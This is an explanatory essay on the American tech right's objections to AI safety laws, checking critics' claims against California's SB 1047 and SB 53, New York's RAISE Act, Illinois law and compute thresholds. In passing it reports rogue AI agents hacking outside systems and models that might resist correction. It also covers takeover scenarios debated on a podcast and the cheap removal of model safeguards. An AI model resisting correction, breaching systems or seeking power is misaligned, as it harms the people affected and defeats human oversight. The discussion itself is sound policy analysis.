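# The tech right's critique of AI safety regulation

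## What do safety advocates ask for, and who objects?

Since 2023, researchers, non-profits, donors and some AI company staff in the United States have asked lawmakers for rules to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. They are usually called AI safety advocates. The tech right has opposed most of their requests. It is a loose group of investors, writers, think tanks and officials on the American right who favour fast AI development and light regulation.

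Neither safety advocates nor the tech right have an agreed programme. Some safety advocates want a ban on superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, while others have asked only that companies disclose their safety practices. On the tech right, some people treat an AI takeover as science fiction and others expect superintelligence within ten years. Several of the main figures have also changed position since 2023, so claims about what either side wants need to specify who held the view and when.

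### Frontier models and the harms in question

The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado describes the term "frontier" as an attempt to pick out a few models that could cause unusually serious harm, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. She adds that the term is hard to define, because a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

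Lawmakers therefore look for something a company can count, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a huge body of text and other data. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data, then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many.

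A compute threshold is a rule that applies legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power ("compute"). It is appealing because a developer can estimate compute before anyone has tested the model, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is more than a decade of evidence for this pattern, known as "scaling laws".

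Safety advocates most fear three kinds of catastrophe. A model might guide someone without expert training through making a biological weapon. It might find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Developers might also lose control of a system. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainers, but this doesn't guarantee that the model has the goals they intended, and a very capable system with other goals might resist correction. Amodei adds a fourth concern, AI that does AI research, because it could bring on the other dangers sooner.

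The evidence for these fears is uneven. Amodei treats the cyber risk as already present, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". Anthropic sells these models, so he isn't a disinterested judge of their power, but others have also reported cyberattacks with AI agents. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions a hacker who used such agents in October 2026 to breach more than a hundred company websites, and a hacking incident in July involving hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents.

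Some of Amodei's staff have gone much further than he has. Daniel Castro recounts in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals) at Anthropic, agreed with the warning and estimated the probability of that outcome at above 10 percent. These are personal judgements by people close to the work, and nobody has a method for measuring such a probability.

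Many people with these fears belong to or came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reasoning and evidence to work out how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least 10 percent of one's income to effective charities. Its adherents later took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of them in safety. The tech right often uses the movement's name for the whole safety camp, including people who have nothing to do with it.

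### How the requests changed

The requests of 2023 were sweeping. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended to a Senate subcommittee that an agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. Under licensing, a company must get government approval before it trains or releases a model. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included a licensing body in a framework for legislation that September.

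Much of the tech right's picture of the safety agenda dates from those months. It fairly describes what several prominent people wanted then, but not what Anthropic wanted. Looking back, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company saw a high risk that early legislation would create pointless compliance work and miss the real dangers. He gives two reasons that free-market economists would recognise: regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs (a point he credits to Friedrich Hayek), and the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. A chief executive's account of his own past moderation deserves some suspicion, but Anthropic's conduct fits this one. In 2024 the company asked California's legislature to remove from SB 1047 the provisions allowing enforcement before any harm had occurred.

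Safety advocates' main request in 2024 was California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm, but it would not have required them to get a licence. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

In 2025 most of the legislative effort went into transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but don't let the state block a model. Amodei lists the ones Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. The company also asked for a federal standard. He reasoned that disclosure would show which risks were real, and lawmakers could then write narrow rules against those. Other advocates wanted far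 more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the leading laboratories say they are building. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that "it is time to go beyond transparency" and proposed treating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The tester could be a public agency, or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable danger. Amodei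 would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report incidents promptly.

Critics who suspect that each modest request is a step towards a bigger one can find support in this essay. Amodei says of transparency laws and similar measures that "they have felt like all that was possible", and he already mentions tougher rules for a time when AI resembles weapons-grade nuclear material more than an aircraft. His defence is that the requests changed because the risks did. The sequence of events fits both readings, so the choice between them depends on whether the dangers of 2026 are as real as he says.

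In 2026, safety advocates also asked for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that companies elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it. Amodei made a fuller case in a September essay. White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI backed him. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

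### The investors

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI start-ups. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the founding text of the opposition, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people own and control AI like any other technology, and that killer robots belong in films. He considered five risks and rejected four: that AI will kill us, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or cause ruinous inequality. He accepted the fifth, that AI "will make it easier for bad people to do bad things", in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023). His answer was to enforce existing criminal law and use AI for defence. He therefore shares safety advocates' worry about weapons and hacking but rejects their remedy, a narrower disagreement than the one over loss of control.

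Andreessen's later argument is more about economics. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the number one threat to start-ups, which it named Little Tech. A start-up can't spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions in revenue, so a rule that barely affects a large company may keep a small rival out of the market. That reasoning is sound for rules that cover start-ups, but many safety proposals cover only the developers of the largest models. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, June 2026), Andreessen still named regulation and policy choices among the biggest barriers to progress. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, listed him in March 2026 as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

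David Sacks, a venture investor and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, co-chairs that council. He was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, and the press still sometimes calls him that. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the role in October, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), and leads a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

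Sacks has long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means steering regulation towards the industry's interest and away from the public's, and he repeated the charge on his podcast in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes his September reply to Amodei. Sacks wrote that the leading companies are free to slow down by themselves, and that they should stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law and for an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people injured by a product sue its maker. He thinks the threat of such lawsuits, together with market pressure, already disciplines AI companies. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

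Sacks isn't against all regulation, however. In an interview that Bloomberg reported and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) relayed in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said that the United States should have some transparency and auditing standards, as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. He also agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that companies releasing unsafe models could face civil and even criminal cases. His position on disclosure is close to Anthropic's in 2025, but they still disagree about the power to block a release and about coordinated slowing.

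### The free-market analysts

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for more than a decade for "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should be free to try things by default and the state should step in when someone shows actual harm. He and Nicholas Thielman applied this idea to the Sanders-Casar bill in September 2026. In R Street's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), they call the bill a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing, with some of the most radical measures in the history of American legislation.

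Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who led AI policy at the Abundance Institute in 2025, also argues that the law should target harmful uses of AI and not the models themselves, because a general-purpose model has millions of uses, most of them harmless. He would have the law punish fraud or an unsafe medical device regardless of the software involved. This approach works well for familiar harms that courts can remedy afterwards, but less well for the kind of harm on which safety advocates base their case, such as an engineered epidemic, which courts may be able to do little to remedy.

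### The writers who expect transformative AI

Some opponents of AI regulation expect AI to become very powerful. Dean Ball, for example, was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank close to the tech right. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with roots in effective altruism, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He also described bleak futures in which machines do nearly all cognitive work and most people live on the margins of the economy.

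Ball disagrees with safety advocates on two points. He thinks it unlikely that a model will turn on humanity by itself. He argues that violent conquest is costly and destroys value, and that the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, so an AI seeking power would do better to make itself economically useful. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that military competition could push governments to hand their armed forces to AI, which could then take power without an uprising. Ball replied that the military's actual problem is slow adoption and that connecting its equipment will take 15 or 20 years. His reply addresses the near-term scenario but not the later one. Ball also concedes that a world with well-aligned AI would be hard to tell apart from one with misaligned AI that creates a lot of wealth. Safety advocates could fairly take this as an argument for testing.

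His other objection is that it is too early to write rules for the long-term problem. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency" because early rules shape the industry and are hard to undo, and that nobody yet understands the problem well enough to write them. He gave the example of open-source AI, which might turn out to limit the power of a few companies, so a law restricting it now could remove a remedy that people later need. Ball does not apply this objection to every danger. He mocked the idea that if a terrorist uses AI to cause a pandemic, it is enough to hold the terrorist liable, and said that AI companies have some responsibility to reduce well-known risks of misuse.

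Ball has changed jobs since then, though the *Biography* page on his website still lists his older positions. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team. By August he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures and only a non-resident fellow at the Foundation, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), which is critical of him. This doesn't weaken his arguments, but he now makes them as an employee of a company that frontier rules would bind. At Harvard in October, he urged his audience to reject the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably displace humans as the force behind society, The Harvard Crimson reported.

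Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, also expects AI to upend institutions. In *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024), he called most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature, but oversight of the leading laboratories prudent. He accepted compute thresholds as a temporary way to choose which companies should test their models and disclose the results. On that point he is closer to many safety advocates than to Andreessen.

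### The populist right

The tech right has populist rivals within the Republican Party, who distrust large technology companies, worry about jobs and children, and often want more regulation of AI. Hawley, who co-wrote the 2023 licensing framework, introduced a bill with Blumenthal in 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced AI for federal evaluation before deploying it. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the superintelligence statement that October. When Sacks stepped down as czar, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told The Verge that Sacks had been "a political disaster".

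In November, Castro warned in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) that these Republicans could join progressive Democrats to limit the pace of AI development. He prefers a coalition of moderates from both parties who want faster adoption. Neither the right nor the Trump administration has a single view of AI regulation. Administration officials spent September attacking effective altruism, and Forlini notes that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. Yet Amodei had welcomed the president's executive order as a step towards a greater role for government in AI.

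### How to test an objection

An objection to AI safety regulation is sound only if it addresses something that someone with influence has proposed and the evidence supports its predictions about that proposal.

Critics often complain that safety advocates want companies to get the government's permission before releasing a model. That accurately describes Altman's 2023 testimony and roughly describes Amodei's June 2026 proposal. It doesn't describe SB 53, which gives California no power to block a release. Even for the first two proposals, critics still need evidence that a permission rule would do more harm through delay and lost competition than it would prevent.

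## Did critics describe California's AI safety bills correctly?

SB 1047 is the best test of how accurately the tech right described a safety bill, because its critics made specific claims that can be checked against the text. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, the legislature passed a much-amended version at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Some complaints that were fair in February were wrong by August, partly because lawmakers had amended the bill in response to them.

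### What SB 1047 required

The bill targeted a short list of disasters, which its final text called critical harms. The list covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered losses on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. Ordinary fraud and defamation weren't on the list.

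The first version, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, they had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a dangerous capability, or come close to one, even after outsiders had modified it. Developers who certified this under penalty of perjury were exempt from most of the other duties. Those who couldn't were still allowed to train the model unless an unreasonable risk of disaster remained, but they had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft, keep the ability to shut it down and follow guidance from a new state office.

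The version that lawmakers passed, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had no such exemption. It required every developer of a large enough model to take "reasonable care", the standard courts have long applied in negligence cases. Developers had to publish a redacted safety plan, test the model before release, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. From 2026 they also had to hire an outside auditor every year. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They judged that risk themselves and needed nobody's approval, though a court might later find that they had judged it wrongly.

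| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar capability; no cost test | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost; also very large modifications of such models |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the plan will prevent critical harm | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks |
| Lying to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
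| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Training, and the copies and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Main fines | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30%; no harm necessary | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%; only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such condition |
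| State body | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |

Some of these changes came before August. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed ending the exemption, and the cost test was in the bill by July. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the August amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care and the Division with a smaller board, and stopped the Attorney General from suing until critical harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for that last change.

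The passed text doesn't fully support that last point. It let the Attorney General sue for any violation, and although the main fines depended on harm, injunctions did not. So the state may have kept more power to act before harm occurred than Anthropic wanted or supporters admitted.

### Jail for developers

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, warned in a June letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) reproduced part of the letter. Andreessen Horowitz wrote more carefully of "civil and in some cases criminal liability". Brookings quotes an unnamed critic who said the new state office could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

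In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) answered that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about a model. He was right about the law, and Y Combinator's claim was false for every version of the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's sentence was literally true until August, because an executive who lied in a certification would have committed a crime. It was false of the bill that passed.

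The fear had some basis in the February text, under which an executive would swear to a forecast about a model that did not yet exist. An honest forecast that turned out wrong would not have been perjury, but a prosecutor could still have asked a jury to decide what the executive had believed. Brookings mentions that this made some people worry about an ambitious prosecutor. It also notes that perjury convictions are rare because intent is hard to prove, so dropping the clause probably weakened the bill only slightly.

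### Start-ups

Senator Scott Wiener's office promised in its launch announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that the duties "do not apply to startups developing less potent models". That exemption depended on how capable a startup's model was. The February bill had no cost test, and it covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, small companies can match the previous year's leading models for much less money. Within a few years the bill might well have covered some of these companies, so the complaint about startups was partly true of the first version.

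Wiener wrote that this worry led him to add the $100 million test. After that the complaint was mostly false, but critics kept making it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to him on 2 August that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Brookings reports that the firm also said the bill "applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. In the final text, a company that fine-tuned someone else's large model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared for "budding coders and entrepreneurs", who do not have budgets that large.

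Wiener also overstated his case when he told the firms that start-ups weren't covered. A start-up that spent $100 million of venture capital on one training run would have had to meet every requirement in the bill.

A narrower version of the objection holds up better. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, accepts that SB 1047 covered only the most resource-heavy models but argues that the costs would have spread to start-ups, which build their products on those models. That is plausible, but Engine gives no figure, and a few million dollars of audits and testing is small compared with a $100 million training run. Start-ups would have lost more if a developer had delayed a model or withheld it from California.

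Y Combinator also thought courts might apply the bill to something like Google's search algorithm, but the bill's thresholds make that far-fetched. It wrongly thought that companies outside California would be free of the burden and would have a reason to stay away. The bill made no exception for them, and Wiener read it as covering any developer that does business in the state.

Its complaint about loose drafting was fairer. The final definition of a "derivative" included copies fine-tuned with less than the threshold amount of computing power at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars, although such fine-tuning is the usual way to strip a model's safeguards. The drafters probably meant to include these copies, but a court would have had to determine that.

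### Open-weight models

Fortune (2024) reported Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", and Wiener's letter quotes the charge that the shutdown and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". The argument about shutdown is that once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. If the law requires the ability to do so before training begins, nobody can lawfully plan to publish the weights.

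Whether the shutdown rule covered copies outside a developer's control depends on the version of the bill. The February text defined a full shutdown as covering all copies and derivatives held by "a person", without saying that this person was the developer. Wiener said he had never meant to include copies outside a developer's control. An amendment of 20 June limited the rule to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but put no such limit on "a covered model", which Brookings concedes could have confused people. The August text applied the limit to covered models too. The claim by Li and others that the shutdown rule would end open-weight releases was therefore a reasonable reading of the earlier drafts but a false reading of the final bill.

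The bill would still have restricted open-weight releases, because it required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives would enable a critical harm. Their safety plans also had to address changes that other people might make to the model. Brookings cites evidence that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the best open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model knew enough to help build a biological weapon, a jury could easily have found that publishing its weights was careless. A company that sells access through its own servers could have met the same duty more easily, because it can monitor users and repair weak safeguards.

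Critics were wrong to call the final bill a ban, but right that it put a special burden on the largest open-weight models. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations by July 2024, so the burden would have fallen on future models. Safety advocates would say the burden was deliberate, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after publication. Critics who value open weights as a check on a few large companies disagree with these advocates, and no amendment to the shutdown clause could have resolved that disagreement.

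### Liability for misuse

In June 2024 a coalition of critics argued in a letter, posted by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused for various harmful purposes" before training began. Y Combinator wanted to place responsibility on the people who abuse a model, because "developers cannot predict all possible applications".

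The coalition was wrong to say that the bill required a guarantee. Developers had to exclude the possibility of dangerous capabilities only if they wanted the exemption, and those who couldn't could proceed under a safety plan. The plan had to give reasonable assurance, and by the summer the bill specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Still, "reasonably exclude the possibility" is a demanding standard for a model that doesn't exist yet. Few developers could have used the exemption honestly, and the legislature was right to drop it.

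No version of SB 1047 made developers liable for misuse in general, because the bill covered only catastrophes. The final text also excluded harms from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harms to which the model had not materially contributed. A developer would have owed nothing under the bill if a fraudster had used its model to write convincing emails. If a terrorist had used the model to make a pathogen that killed thousands, the developer might have been liable, but only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

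So critics were partly right that the bill made developers responsible for what other people do. Y Combinator objected to that in principle, as it was entitled to. Dean Ball also opposed the bill, but his remark about terrorists showed that he doesn't share that principle.

Wiener's defence on this point was weaker than his defence on jail. He called the new liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law", since anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer for negligence. But the bill left those lawsuits in place and added its own penalties, so it could only increase a developer's total liability. For a training run that cost $100 million, the fine would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, before any damages. Wiener also misdescribed the bill in a July letter that accused others of doing so. He wrote that the Attorney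 General could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but according to Brookings that limit was added in August, and the February text allowed fines without any harm.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for reasons that differed from most of the industry's. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he did not want a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted by The Verge Today.

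Engine attributes Newsom's veto to concern about start-ups. His veto message is closer to the opposite complaint, that the bill did not cover small developers. His objection doesn't settle whether model size is a good guide to danger, but he later signed a law that also relies on it.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener also wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but places most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it much harder to object that the law burdens start-ups. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when it releases a new model. The law also creates a channel for companies and the public to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and calls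 for yearly recommendations for updating it (Governor of California, 2025).

SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no bar on releasing a dangerous model and no annual audit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law allows 15 days for most incident reports, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay that, so the law relies more on publicity and whistleblowers than on fines.

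Some inaccurate descriptions persisted in the debate over SB 53. Engine told start-ups that developers would have to share their safety plans every three months. Large developers instead send a quarterly summary of the risks from models that they use internally. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), those summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. Engine, which had opposed SB 1047, also conceded that SB 53 would not add cost and uncertainty on the same scale as the earlier bill.

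*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of how SB 53 works in practice, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. It describes how a legislature may entrench bad rules if it acts early and leave people exposed if it waits. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and the state checks what they say. This meets Newsom's demand for an empirical basis fairly directly.

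Checking is the less developed part of the law. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, and that it needs more capacity to evaluate models. Until then, a company could comply by publishing a vague framework that commits it to very little. Several of the writers have since moved to Anthropic, to the safety funder Coefficient Giving or to the California office that receives the reports, so they have some stake in the law's success.

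The law also has a defender outside the safety camp. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts it among several state bills that emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the fight in California. Engine, however, thought its approach to liability still resembled SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature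 rewrite it, and the amendment became law in March 2026 (IAPP, *The new frontier*).

The rewritten RAISE Act does not ban the release of models, so anyone who describes it as a power to block them is describing the 2025 bill. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences from California's law "minor but meaningful". For example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

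Illinois has gone further than either. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, so nobody yet knows what they will cost or find. The auditor checks whether a developer is complying with the law but can't stop a release.

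Lawyers disagree about how much of a burden the laws impose together. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model with shared definitions and thresholds. The second description is more accurate for these three laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers can also meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards, if the federal government adopts them.

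### Why Ball opposed one bill and backed the other

Ball attacked SB 1047 within days of its introduction. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a February 2024 essay in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, he objected that the bill regulated models instead of what people do with them, and that the developer of an open-weight model could hardly vouch for everything others might do with it. That October, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worries much more than Ball does about losing control of AI, proposed an alternative in *Time*. Leading companies would disclose what their models can do and what goals they train them to have, publish their reasoning about safety, and protect whistleblowers.

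SB 53 does much of this. In August 2025 Ball credited its drafters with restraint and respect for technical reality, and he later joined the advisory group for the Carnegie study of how to implement it. His view of AI law had changed less than the bills had, and his worry about path dependency explains much of why he judged them differently. A duty of care backed by large penalties would have left judges to decide, case by case, what safe development means. A duty to publish leaves that question open, and the published information might show which later rules are worth having.

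Ball's support for SB 53 suggests that the objections about criminal penalties, liability, shutdown and control over releases were to particular clauses, because they no longer applied to a bill without those clauses. Newsom's complaint about size still applies to SB 53 nearly as well as to SB 1047, and people who want only Congress to regulate frontier models have no more reason to like SB 53 than SB 1047. Ball's support also doesn't show how the bill answers critics who doubt that catastrophic risk is real, since he never shared that doubt.

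### The return of the kill switch

After a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Newsom ordered California agencies in September 2026 to draft stronger rules. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

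The recommendations came out on 18 November. They include baseline safety standards, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that most incidents would have to be reported to the state within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shutdown power would go further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to switch off their own models but left shutdown orders to the courts. The claim that California wants to control frontier models directly would therefore be accurate for this plan, although it would have been wrong about SB 53.

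The objection that regulation would hurt start-ups could also become true. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes the oversight and baseline standards as applying to "all AI developers" and does not mention the cost and revenue tests that kept small companies out of the earlier bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, but lawmakers may well restore an exemption when they write the bill.

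## Do computing-power thresholds catch the dangerous models?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use the same threshold, 10^26 operations, to identify frontier models. The threshold is only a proxy for danger, and critics complain that it is such a poor one that it burdens harmless models and misses harmful ones. Some arithmetic and a few company disclosures are enough to test much of that complaint.

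### Counting the operations

For each token of text, a language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Training adds a backward pass, in which the software works out how much each parameter contributed to the model's error, at a cost of about four more. That is where the six in the rule of thumb comes from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

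Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold. EU law presumes that a model trained with this much computing power poses systemic risk, so its developer has to evaluate it and report serious incidents. SB 53 would impose no duties on a company whose largest model used this much.

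The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers had already borrowed the 10^26 figure. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that no research identifies 10^26 as the level where catastrophic risk begins. Most supporters of SB 1047 described the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

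Outsiders can rarely calculate the training compute of recent models, because most leading companies keep the number of parameters and the amount of training data secret. Many newer models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. A public estimate can easily be several times too high or too low.

### How capable models slip under the line

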